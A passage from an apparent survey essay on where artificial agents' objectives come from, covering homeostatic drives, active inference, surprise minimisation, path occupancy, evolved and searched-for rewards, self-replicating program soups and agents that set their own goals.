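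The agent computes this reward from its own condition, but the reward also depends on the set points. If an engineer changed the temperature set point from 37 degrees to 20, the same rule would train the agent to cool itself. Animals get their set points from evolution, but an engineer chooses a robot's. The engineer could also add the temperature of a warehouse to the quantities the agent regulates, with a set point of 4 degrees. The formula would then be an ordinary reward for refrigeration, since it doesn't distinguish the agent's needs from tasks it has been given.

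### Active inference

Keramati and Gutkin point out that drive can also be read as surprise, the negative log probability of finding the organism in its present state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that they used active inference to explain why an organism has set points at all.

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed. The agent updates its beliefs to fit what it observes, and picks actions that it expects to lead to low "free energy". Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, give a version in which the expected free energy of the next step has two parts:

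G = E[ln pred(s′) − ln pref(s′)] + E[−ln p(o | s′)]

The first part, called risk, measures how much the agent's predictions for the next state, pred, differ from a distribution of preferred states, pref. The second, called ambiguity, is high if the agent could infer little about its state from the observation o. The agent favours actions with a low G. Other versions define the preferences over observations instead of states.

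Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. The first is always warm, but its thermometer gives random readings. The second is warm half the time and has a working thermometer. The table shows G for each room if the preferred distribution gives warmth a probability of 90% or 99%.

| Room | Warmth preferred at 90% | Warmth preferred at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly warm, random thermometer | 0.80 | 0.70 |
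| Warm half the time, working thermometer | 0.51 | 1.61 |

With the weaker preference, the agent accepts an even chance of being cold to avoid a useless thermometer, whereas with the stronger one it goes where it is certain to be warm. Somebody or something has to set the strength of that preference. Friston and Constant (2026) include prior preferences in a minimal definition of agency, alongside beliefs and minimising expected free energy. Preferences serve as desires in their account, so an active inference agent has an objective built in from the start.

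### The dark room

A well-known objection is that an agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise would find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

Defenders answer that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that agents have prior beliefs about the states they should find themselves in. Some of these beliefs are innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, and others come from experience. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human doesn't expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might. If a person's model gives prolonged darkness a probability of 1% and a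 bat's gives it 50%, the surprise is 4.6 nats for the person and 0.7 for the bat.

This answers the objection well, but it uses "expect" in an unusual sense. A prisoner who has spent ten years in a dark cell correctly predicts each morning that it will be dark, and still wants to get out. To reproduce that desire, the model has to keep giving darkness a low probability however much darkness the agent sees. Because no evidence can change this probability, it is effectively a preference.

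The reply therefore has one point in common with the inheritance argument, which is that an agent needs something other than predictability to rank a dark room against a garden. In the reply, the agent's prior beliefs provide that ranking.

### Preferences compared with rewards

Any reward function R can be rewritten as a preferred distribution by making each state's preferred probability proportional to e^(kR(s)), where k is a positive number. The risk then becomes

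constant − k · (expected reward) − (entropy of the predicted states)

As k grows, the reward outweighs everything else, so the agent with the lowest expected free energy is the one with the highest expected reward. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, study how active inference can maximise reward. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, prove that in an environment without randomness, and with discounting over an unlimited future, an active-inference agent behaves like one that gets a reward of 1 in every state except death.

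At ordinary values of k, a preference is not quite a reward. An agent whose preference gives warmth a probability of 90% would, if it could choose its chance of being warm, choose 90%, which makes the risk 0. An agent rewarded for warmth would choose 100%. The ambiguity term also has no counterpart in an ordinary reward function, because it depends on how much the agent's sensors reveal.

But preferences rank outcomes, as rewards do, and people write an artificial agent's preferences. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote wanted their agent's preferences to have as little structure as possible, so they made it prefer all states equally except those in which it had run out of energy. The agent had a reason to eat only because of this exception.

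### Learning to keep things predictable

Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, or SMiRL, leaves out the built-in preferences. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, got the idea from the way organisms maintain order in disruptive surroundings. Their agent alternates between learning how probable each kind of observation is and improving its policy to reach more probable ones. One can write the reward as

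r = ln p(s)

where p comes from what the agent has seen so far.

An agent spends eight of its first ten steps in the left cell of the three-cell corridor and one in each of the others. Its reward is then ln 0.8 (−0.22) for staying at the left and ln 0.1 (−2.30) for moving to the middle, so it stays at the left. If it had started at the other end, it would probably have come to prefer that end. Its set point comes from its own history, so its objective is closer to one that nobody chose than anything in the homeostatic model.

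Berseth and colleagues trained agents to avoid surprise. Without any reward for the task, the agents learned to play Tetris and Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling over, and escape enemies in a maze. Avoiding surprise presumably leads to good play in Tetris because a board that the player keeps clearing looks much the same from one moment to the next, while a neglected pile of blocks can take many forms.

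SMiRL is nearly the opposite of curiosity, yet curious agents also learned to play games well. The success of both methods depends heavily on the choice of environment. Avoiding surprise helps where the world gets worse if the agent does nothing, and Berseth and colleagues designed SMiRL for unstable environments. In a stable environment, SMiRL would give the agent no reason to leave the dark room, because the agent has no innate belief that it belongs somewhere else.

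### Keeping many futures open

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that an agent's goal is to "occupy" as much as it can of the space of possible future actions and states, rather than to collect reward. In their account, food and safety matter only because they let the agent keep moving. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes this as reversing the usual explanation of curiosity as a means to reward.

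The formula gives the agent more for doing something improbable:

r = −α ln π(a | s) − β ln p(s′ | s, a)

π is the agent's own probability of taking the action, p is the probability of the state that follows, and α and β are weights. Averaged over time, this rewards varied actions and, if β is above 0, unpredictable results. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the measure is the only one that satisfies three conditions: rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the amounts for successive parts of a path add up.

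In the corridor, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the best policy spends about half its time in the middle cell and a quarter at each end. An agent that maximised one-step empowerment would go to the middle and stay there. If the left cell has an off button, the agent presses it on about one in every 5,600 steps that start there. Being off allows only one action forever and so has a value of 0, while the left cell has a value of about 8.6. The agent therefore has a strong tendency to survive, even though the formula has no term for survival.

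In one experiment, an agent lived in four rooms, each with a small food source, and lost a unit of energy at every step. It explored all the rooms and headed directly for food when its energy was low. An agent with a reward for food stayed near one source most of the time, and one that moved at random soon died. In another experiment, a simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food the cat had been near. The mouse went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a mouse with a reward of 1 for each step alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. In a third experiment, an agent controlling a cart with a pole swung the pole from side to side, while an agent with the same reward for each step alive kept it nearly upright.

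Those comparisons suggest that rewarding variety, rather than survival, made the agents' behaviour varied. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows that the problem of surviving can be reduced to reinforcement learning with a particular reward function. Agents with a simple reward for staying alive did survive in these experiments, but they behaved repetitively.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found a similar contrast with active inference. They put food in two opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, and the agent had to visit a corner to find out whether it had food. The more strictly the active-inference agent chose the action with the lowest expected free energy, the longer it lived and the less it explored. At a level of strictness where the two kinds of agent lived about equally long, the path-occupancy agent travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active-inference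 agent 3.8 times.

### What counts as death

The path-occupancy principle comes close to an objective without a human-specified reward, at least in the narrow sense. Its formula does not refer to any task, and the same formula worked for a mouse, a cart and a four-legged robot. It is still a reward, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge by calling it an intrinsic reward. Zhou and colleagues observe more generally that an agent with intrinsic motivation still maximises a single number.

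How often the agent turns itself off also depends on choices outside the part of the formula that measures variety. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, the corridor agent presses the off button on 16% of the steps it begins in the left cell. If ten sleeping states replace the single off state, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, and the agent can move freely among them, it has ten actions at each step while asleep, compared with at most three while awake. With γ back at 0.9 and the rest of the corridor unchanged, the agent then presses the button on about 85% of the steps it begins in the left cell.

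A small change to the formula removes the agent's incentive to survive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider measuring the variety of an agent's actions relative to an even choice among those available. A state with nine actions is then worth no more than a state with one, and the best policy is to act at random, even next to a cliff. They reject this version because it defeats the purpose of occupying space, which is sensible but means that they chose the formula for the behaviour it produces.

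In the grid worlds, death follows from how the environment works, because an agent with no energy can't move. For the four-legged robot, the designers decided what counted as the end. Its episode ended if its torso touched the ground or rose above a maximum height, even though a real robot lying on its side could still wave its legs. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe these endings as the only conditions they imposed from outside. The robot learned to steady itself, walk, jump and spin.

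The robot's training therefore kept an end-of-episode signal, which Burda and colleagues removed when they tested curiosity. If the designers had ended the episode whenever the robot stood up, it would have learned to stay on the ground from the same formula. The designers defined failure, though not success, so the robot's objective was partly human-specified even in the narrow sense. In the grid worlds with energy, the agent's objective was human-specified only in the broad sense.

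Active inference and path occupancy may be similar here. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report Kiefer's argument that they differ mainly in how they keep the agent alive. Active inference does so explicitly, through a preference for survival, while path occupancy does so indirectly, because a dead agent has no future paths to occupy.

### An agent that plans without rewards

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) goes further, describing a "self-preserving agent" that uses no reward signal and doesn't maximise reward. The agent has internal states, such as how much water is in its body, and gets stuck in a death state if it fails to regulate them.

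Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, develop the planning method. A task consists of a goal and some constraints, and the agent computes its best chance of reaching the goal without breaking a constraint:

κ(x) = max over a of [ f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) · E κ(x′) ]

f₁ is the probability of reaching the goal at this step without breaking a constraint. f₂ is the probability that neither has happened yet, so that the agent can carry on. In the main example, a honey badger has to fetch a key, collect honey and flowers and take them to a friend, stopping at a lake so that it doesn't die of thirst. Its best plan succeeds 30% of the time and breaks a constraint 70% of the time.

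The case against reward is that adding up rewards throws away information. A value function holds one total that mixes successes with failures and early events with late ones, whereas this agent also records which events its plan will cause and when. It can therefore reuse a plan for a new task, or check in advance how likely the plan is to kill it. The Alignment Forum post *Reward is not necessary* reproduces Ringstrom's example of a video game character who can carry at most 999 coins. A model of the character's purse stops at 999, while a sum of rewards can keep rising after the purse is full.

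These are real advantages for planning, but the equation for κ has the same form as the one Bowling and colleagues derived for ordinary rewards, with f₁ in place of the reward and f₂ in place of a discount factor that varies from step to step. A reward of 1 for success would therefore lead to the same maximum chance of succeeding, though it would not record the events or make the agent prefer the faster of two equally safe plans.

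In a forum discussion of *Reward is not necessary*, one participant objected that an agent without rewards could still be maximising expected utility. Another replied that an agent always seeking more empowerment is not maximising any quantity over its lifetime. The inheritance argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that the agent have some criterion for choosing between plans.

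Ringstrom and Schrater raise the main difficulty themselves. If one asks where rewards come from, one can just as well ask where goals and constraints come from. Their answer is that the agent can judge a goal by how much empowerment it would gain:

value of a key = empowerment with the key − empowerment without it

If the agent can reliably reach 4 places without the key and 16 with it, the key is worth log₂ 16 − log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The agent receives no external reward for picking up the key. It calculates the key's value from its model of the world and of itself, so the same key might be worthless to an agent that could climb over the wall. Death leaves an agent with no options, so it also learns to avoid dying of thirst.

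This explains why a badger would want a key or a drink of water, but it less clearly explains the honey and flowers. Delivering flowers doesn't give the badger more options unless the friend opens up new ones in return. Ringstrom and Schrater supplied that goal themselves, along with the bodily states, how quickly water runs out, and the level at which the badger dies. If they had left out thirst, the badger would have had no reason to visit the lake.

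### The machine's needs and its maker's

Ringstrom and Schrater define an agent as a system that can interpret what something means for its own structure and treat that as a reason to act. On this view, water is valuable to a badger itself, so it doesn't matter much who built the badger.

Guckelsberger and Salge write that enactive AI requires an autonomous agent with a "truly intrinsic value function". They suggest that empowerment could be that function because it depends on the agent's own body. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* describes an organism as a natural end, meaning that it maintains itself for no purpose beyond continuing to do so. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) argues that any theory of agency has to rest on the thermodynamics of how life began and maintains itself.

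By that standard, the simulated agents have no needs. The energy of an agent in a grid is a number in a computer's memory, and when it reaches 0 nothing wears out or decays. The researchers can set it back to 30 and run the program again.

A robot with a real battery is a better candidate for an agent that needs no human-specified reward, since it stops when the battery is empty whether or not anyone wrote a rule about it. But the robot can't learn from stopping, because it can't update its policy once it is off. To learn to recharge in time, it needs a signal while it is still running, and in practice an engineer decides whether that signal starts at 20% charge or at 5%. The engineer also created the need to recharge by giving the robot a battery instead of a mains cable.

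A robot's need for charge could be its own even though an engineer is responsible for it. Similarly, dog breeders chose the bulldog's short nose, but the dog is the one that struggles to breathe. Whether the robot's need is its own depends on what one thinks a machine must be like before anything can matter to it. The formulas for drive, free energy and path occupancy give the same results either way.

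The question of who specified the need is easier to settle. If an engineer wrote down the right level of charge, the objective is human-specified in the narrow sense, as a thermostat's is. If the engineer only built a body that runs down and installed a general formula, the objective is human-specified in the broad sense. A machine that repaired and rebuilt its own body would be harder to classify, because after enough repairs it might need things its maker never thought of.

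## Rewards produced by evolution and by search

An animal's set points come from natural selection, as do hunger, thirst and the taste for sugar, so nobody chose them the way a designer chooses a robot's. If evolution can produce a reward that nobody specified, a program that imitates evolution might produce one for an artificial agent.

Most attempts start with a score that people wrote and search for the reward function or learning rule that leads to the highest score. A few use no such score and let simulated creatures or programs compete.

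### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish an agent's reward from its fitness. Fitness, F, is a score for the agent's whole life, while the reward is what the agent learns from at each step of that life. The optimal reward function is

r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h)

where h is the history of one life, in which the agent learns from r in an environment drawn at random from some set.

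A limited learner can achieve higher fitness when its reward differs from fitness. Suppose fitness in the three-cell corridor is the number of steps spent in the right-hand cell, and the agent looks only one step ahead. If its reward equals its fitness, staying in the left-hand cell and moving to the middle both earn 0, so it has no reason to move. Adding a reward of 0.5 for the middle cell gives it a reason to move there, and from the middle it can see the reward of 1 in the right-hand cell.

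Singh and colleagues found the same effect in a larger world, a grid of 36 cells divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the two corners changed from one life to the next. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and drinking relieved its thirst for about ten steps on average. A thirsty agent could not eat. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry, and drinking did not raise it directly.

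The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward for each action in each state. Each life lasted 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which gave a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and averaged the agents' fitness under each function over many lives.

| The agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
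|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalizes thirst directly. While the agent is hungry, which is most of the time, being thirsty lowers its reward by 0.04 per step. A drink therefore avoids a total loss of about 0.4 before thirst returns, even if the agent has never found food. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst, but agents with too large a penalty drank enough and ate too seldom.

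With unlimited time, Q-learning would find the best policy for any reward, so an agent rewarded only for eating should eventually learn to drink as well. The penalty for thirst helps because the agent has a limited lifetime in which to learn. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, develops this idea and describes the search as selecting rewards for the agent that serve "the designer's goals".

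In another experiment, the food was inside boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Agents spent 10,000 steps opening boxes without improving their fitness, so they were ready when the food arrived. This is a plausible account of why animals play and explore, and it explains a form of curiosity that researchers elsewhere have had to program by hand.

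Nobody wrote the penalty for thirst, and a programmer would be unlikely to decide that an agent with a full stomach should prefer to be thirsty. But Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function, and the search kept whichever reward led to the highest fitness. If they had defined fitness as the number of steps on which the agent was not thirsty, the same search would have produced an agent that stayed beside the water. The rewards are human-specified in the narrow sense, because people wrote the test of success used to select them.

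### Creatures that inherit their evaluations

David Ackley and Michael Littman had already gone further in 1991, in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their simulated creatures lived among edible plants and predators. Each creature had an action neural network that controlled its behavior and changed with experience. A second neural network, the evaluation network, rated the creature's situation with a single number, based on what it sensed. The creature inherited the evaluation network and could not change it.

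The creature learned from changes in its own rating. Suppose its evaluation network gave 0.2 to open ground and 0.7 to the sight of a plant. Walking up to a plant would raise the rating by 0.5, and training would strengthen the action that led there. A creature whose network rated predators highly would learn to approach them just as efficiently, and would probably leave no offspring. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, with random changes to what their offspring inherited. Populations that could both learn and evolve were more likely to survive than those that could do only one.

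The evaluation network works more like a forecast than a reward. A change in its rating equals the temporal-difference error δ when there is no discounting and the reward R is always 0. Singh and colleagues therefore classify what Ackley and Littman evolved as a secondary reward, meaning a learned or inherited predictor of something more basic. Ackley and Littman did not write down anything more basic, because their program gave creatures no score. More generally, an animal's senses provide a great deal of information that shows only indirectly how well the animal is doing, and *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution can turn this information into "self-generated reinforcement signals".

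Ackley and Littman still decided how much energy a plant contained, how much damage a predator did, and how much energy a creature needed to reproduce. If they had made the plants poisonous, the surviving networks would presumably have rated plants low. They specified the creatures' objective only in the broad sense, because they didn't write the ratings or a test that creatures had to pass. Unlike the random rewards in the corridor, these ratings led to behaviour with a recognisable purpose, such as finding food.

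### Language models that write rewards

Recent searches for rewards have mostly gone back to using an explicit score. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 read the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then wrote 16 reward functions. The program trained an agent on each one and measured how well the agent did the task. GPT-4 then received the best reward function, with a summary of how training had gone, and wrote 16 more. Five separate runs of five rounds each produced 400 reward functions per task.

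Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotic tasks and helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen. The measure of success came with the benchmarks, and for the 20 two-handed tasks it was simply whether the robot had succeeded.

In *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays three roles: one tries unusual reward functions, another makes cautious improvements to the best one, and the third combines good ones. *R2E* also keeps the five best reward functions found so far, whereas Eureka could lose a good one if the next round was worse. The table gives results for three of the tasks, each with its own measure of performance.

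| Reward used in training | Robot arm and cabinet | Allegro hand | Shadow hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for completing the task | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Written by the benchmark's designers | 0.12 | 11.37 | 6.94 |
| Found by Eureka | 0.38 | 19.24 | 4.93 |
| Found by R2E | 1.00 | 23.45 | 8.96 |

The top row shows why a search is useful. A task-completion signal is a poor reward because an untrained robot almost never completes the task, but it works well for choosing between reward functions. The agents never receive the score that Chang and colleagues use to pick the winner, so it serves as fitness rather than reward. The benchmark's designers wrote that score.

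Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) observe in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that Eureka cannot define good performance on its own. In their successor to Eureka, the language model also writes the measures of success, using a description of the machine and the objective in ordinary language, and the system ranks candidate rewards by those measures. It matched or beat Eureka, though the average candidate failed and it needed several runs to find a good one. The user still has to state the objective, but no longer has to turn it into a formula.

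### A learning rule found by search

A search can also change how an agent learns. *Disco RL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a learning rule discovered at Google DeepMind and published in *Nature*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the equations that turn an agent's experience into changes to its network. DiscoRL replaces those equations with another neural network, the meta-network.

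1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it changes the agents at random.
2. Many agents learn by it at once, each in its own environment.
3. The program estimates how well they do, and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have made them do better.
4. It makes that change and repeats the process.

The search found the first version of the DiscoRL rule using 57 Atari games. That version worked in environments that were not used in the search, and a version found using 103 environments performed better. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing methods on several benchmarks. The rule also makes predictions that nobody defined in advance, some of which signalled upcoming large rewards.

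People usually think the learning rule is the part of an agent that most needs human expertise, so this is a substantial step towards removing human input. But the reward still comes from people, because step 3 measures performance by the reward collected, and the makers of the games decided what earned it.

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) replaced those games with random ones, in which untrained neural networks determined what happened after each move. Half the reward depended on whether the agent's move matched a random strategy, and half on a random network's rating of the resulting state. The rule found by searching over 16 such games trained new agents better than its random starting version did on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people. In a simulated moon landing, the average score rose from −185 to 47. DQN, an established method, scored 188 there and did better than the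 discovered rule on all six games designed by people.

So meaningless rewards can help produce a learning rule that is useful elsewhere. This is only one run of the search, but the result makes sense, because a rule for getting more of any reward doesn't depend on what the reward is for. People still had a part in it, since Gaspard kept only games in which a learning agent could beat simple repetitive play, and set the search to increase the agents' reward. An agent that uses the finished rule to learn a moon-landing task also gets its reward from whoever programmed the task.

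### Programs that copy themselves

A search needs a score to determine which candidates to keep. Natural selection uses no such score, and neither do some artificial worlds. In Tierra, an early example, programs competed for memory and processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how they evolved into parasites and partners. But a person had written Tierra's first self-copying program.

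In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language has ten instructions, and any other byte does nothing. The computer does not score the programs. It repeatedly picks two at random, joins them end to end, runs the result, and puts the two halves back. Because the instructions can write anywhere on the joined program, a program can alter both itself and its partner.

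Most meetings between programs have no notable effect, but occasionally a program arises that copies itself over its partner. Seventeen doublings of that program would fill the soup. Copies took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, so mutation was not necessary. Takeovers were very rare in the first 128 rounds, which suggests that the self-copying programs were not there from the start.

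Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Google, later revised this conclusion in *BFF*. They built a test that detects a single copier before it spreads, and counted how many programs they had to examine to find one.

| Source of the programs | Programs examined per copier found |
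|---|---|
| Random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| The soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful extra byte made common | 94,000 |

If the mixture of bytes is right, chance therefore produces copiers faster than the soup does. A copier must still interact with other programs to spread.

The soup is the strongest case for an objective that nobody specified, because after a takeover it is full of programs that are good at copying themselves. By contrast, Eureka needs a measure of success to choose between reward functions, and its search would stop without one. The researchers also measured the soup, by checking how well it could be compressed, but the programs would have evolved the same way without this measurement.

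It is less clear that the copiers have a reward. They don't learn during their lives, and nothing in them computes how well they are doing. "They aim to copy themselves" is just a convenient way to describe which programs remain. Ackley and Littman's creatures did learn from an inherited evaluation, but their ability to reproduce was built into the world. A more complete example than either would be an artificial world where random bytes gave rise to both copying and a reward that programs learn from.

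### What the experimenters still set

Whether copiers arise in a soup depends on its rules. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. Copiers are possible in it, and when the researchers put one in, its copies often took over, but none arose by itself in billions of executions. The shortest copier they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect this is too long to arise by chance. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter, which gives each byte its meaning, is fixed throughout.

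The soup's fixed size also matters, because every new copy destroys something else. If each copy got fresh memory instead, programs that couldn't copy themselves would become a smaller share of the soup but would not disappear.

A person also decides when to stop the run, and that choice affects which program they get from the soup. Sixty per cent of the runs had produced no takeover after 16,000 rounds, and a less patient researcher might have given up on all of them. In soups that use the machine code of the Z80, a real processor, clumsy copiers spread first and more robust ones later replace them.

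These choices set the conditions in which programs evolve, but none of them is a test that a program has to pass. The designer influences the result a great deal, especially if they have built such environments before, but could not have specified in advance the programs that emerge.

An owner who wants something useful can seldom just wait for it to evolve. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) wanted programs that could evaluate polynomials, such as a quadratic or a cubic, so they tested each program on three inputs. A program that got all three right had a 100% chance of interacting with another program, minus a deduction for slowness, while one that failed had a 30% chance.

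Passing the test did not cause a program to be copied, so success still depended on a criterion nobody had written. The first copiers to spread used all 32 of their bytes for copying, and the number of polynomials solved fell as they wiped out programs that could solve them. The number recovered when a more compact copier took over and left room for arithmetic. In some runs, programs evolved to stop early during a test, where slowness counted against them, but to keep running when they met a partner. They did this by responding to a memory register that was nearly always above zero in tests and always zero otherwise.

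Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the computer copied the programs. It solved more of the hard polynomials because programs no longer had to use bytes to reproduce. Leaving the objective to evolution is therefore a disadvantage for someone with a task in mind. The test they added makes the arithmetic human-specified in the narrow sense, though not the copying.

### Evolution and the goals we call our own

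Mathewson thinks evolution could produce rewards without human involvement, though it might take a long time. But Mathewson also asks where natural selection's own fitness function comes from. Natural selection probably doesn't use one. In the grid with food and water, fitness was a line of code that determined which rewards survived the search. In nature, fitness is a biologist's summary of which animals left descendants, and the summary has no effect on which ones do.

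Humans are therefore learning agents whose first rewards nobody specified. These rewards also differ from fitness. People like sugar even where it is plentiful and bad for them, and they use contraception. Similarly, if the world changed so that thirsty agents could eat, the agent with the penalty for thirst would keep making trips for water, because thirst would still lower its reward and it has never had any information about fitness.

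This comparison does not refute the inheritance argument, because the argument's claim about designers covers only built systems, and we too start with criteria we didn't choose. It does undermine a conclusion people often draw from the argument, that an agent's inherited objective can't really be its own. By that reasoning, hardly any human goal would belong to the person who has it. For example, someone may love cooking because evolution made food pleasant and a grandmother taught them to cook, but that love is still their own.

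One reply is that evolution had no purpose for us, whereas an engineer has a purpose for a machine. Suppose a creature that evolved in a soup is strongly attached to its young, and an engineer builds an exact copy of it. The two would make the same choices and resist the same attempts to change them. If owning a goal depends on how the goal works in the agent, for instance whether the agent can weigh it against other goals and would keep it after thinking it over, then either both creatures own their attachment or neither does. Someone who thinks history matters can say the copy is different because the engineer chose its wishes. That view has some appeal, particularly if the engineer did so to make the copy easier to exploit.

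Even on that view, where a goal came from and whose goal it is are separate questions. The engineer is responsible for the copy's attachment, though no one is responsible for the original's. Whether a goal is the agent's own depends at least partly on what the agent can do with it. A self-copying program in the soup can't weigh copying against anything else or consider giving it up, so it has little claim to own that goal, even though no person gave it that goal.

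## Goals that agents form or rewrite for themselves

A self-copying program in a soup of bytes can't consider any goal but copying. More capable agents can end up with goals that their designers never wrote. They can set themselves subgoals, learn a goal in training that differs from their reward, or rewrite their final goal, the one their other goals serve. People say an agent has "its own goals" in all three cases, but only an agent that rewrites its final goal would be choosing an objective in the strongest sense.

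### Agents that invent their own exercises

Children spend much of their time on problems that nobody set them. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey programs that do something similar. They call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", if it generates its own goals and its own learning signals. Unlike a curious agent, which gets a reward for surprises, an autotelic agent represents what it is trying to bring about.

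Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as a position, a picture or a sentence, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. Training repeats four steps.

1. The agent picks a description, such as "red block on blue block".
2. It acts, with the description as an extra input to its policy.
3. It scores the attempt with R and learns from that score.
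4. It updates its record of how well it does on each goal, and picks again.

In ordinary training with several goals, engineers define the goals and supply the rewards. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes agents that choose goals in environments with no reward. A successful agent of this kind ignores random or impossible goals and works from easier goals to harder ones until it has mastered everything it can.

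To do that, the agent needs a rule for picking goals. Suppose a robot arm has practised four of them.

| Goal | Success last week | Success this week | Attempts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 95% | 96% | 900 |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 42% | 300 |
| Toss a coin and get heads | 49% | 50% | 400 |
| Lift the table | 0% | 0% | 5 |

If the rule favours the goal with the most improvement, the arm will practise stacking. If it favours a success rate close to 50%, the arm will toss coins, which is the noisy-television problem again. If it favours whatever the arm has tried least, the arm will strain at the table. The arm needs some rule of this sort, just as the corridor agent did when it picked its own reward.

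People specify such an agent's objective in the narrow sense if they write R, the test of success, for example as code that compares the blocks' positions with a target. If the agent learns both how to describe goals and how to measure its distance from them, people specify the objective only in the broad sense, by writing the rule for picking goals.

### How OaK ranks its subproblems

Sutton wants agents to set their own problems too, but in the service of a reward. His proposed design, OaK, is short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door and stopping there. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps that the agent keeps repeating:

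1. It constructs a feature, which is something it can detect, such as whether a bell is ringing.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what follows when it uses the option.
5. It plans with that model, and so can think about ringing the bell without thinking about each movement of its arm.

Sutton says on Sequoia's podcast that nobody can say in advance what the right abstractions are, because they depend on the agent's world. Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton, in a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, proposed letting the agent alone define subproblems. At MIT two months earlier, he showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026),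 he wants the agent to generate subproblems "in pursuit of reward".

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how the reward can shape them. Their agent forecasts its future reward as a weighted sum of features:

v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

In the subtask for feature i, the agent collects the ordinary reward until it decides to stop, and then receives a stopping value:

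zᵢ(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

Here wᵢ is the feature's present weight and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights it has had. Suppose carrying an umbrella adds 5 to the agent's forecast when it rains and nothing when it is dry. On a dry day, the agent gets a bonus of 5 for stopping while holding the umbrella, so it learns to fetch one before it needs it. The pattern on the umbrella never affects the agent's forecast, so a subtask about patterns would not be useful.

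The reward also influences how the agent carries out a subtask. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to get from one room to another through a gap in the wall. Each step in a field of cells in the first room gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. An agent whose only subgoal is to reach the gap as fast as possible learns to go straight through the field. An agent with the reward-respecting version learns to go around it. Planning was much faster with the option that goes around the field, while the option that goes through it made planning slower than having no option at all. If the designers had given the field a reward of 1 per step instead, the agent would have done best to wander around in it and never reach the gap.

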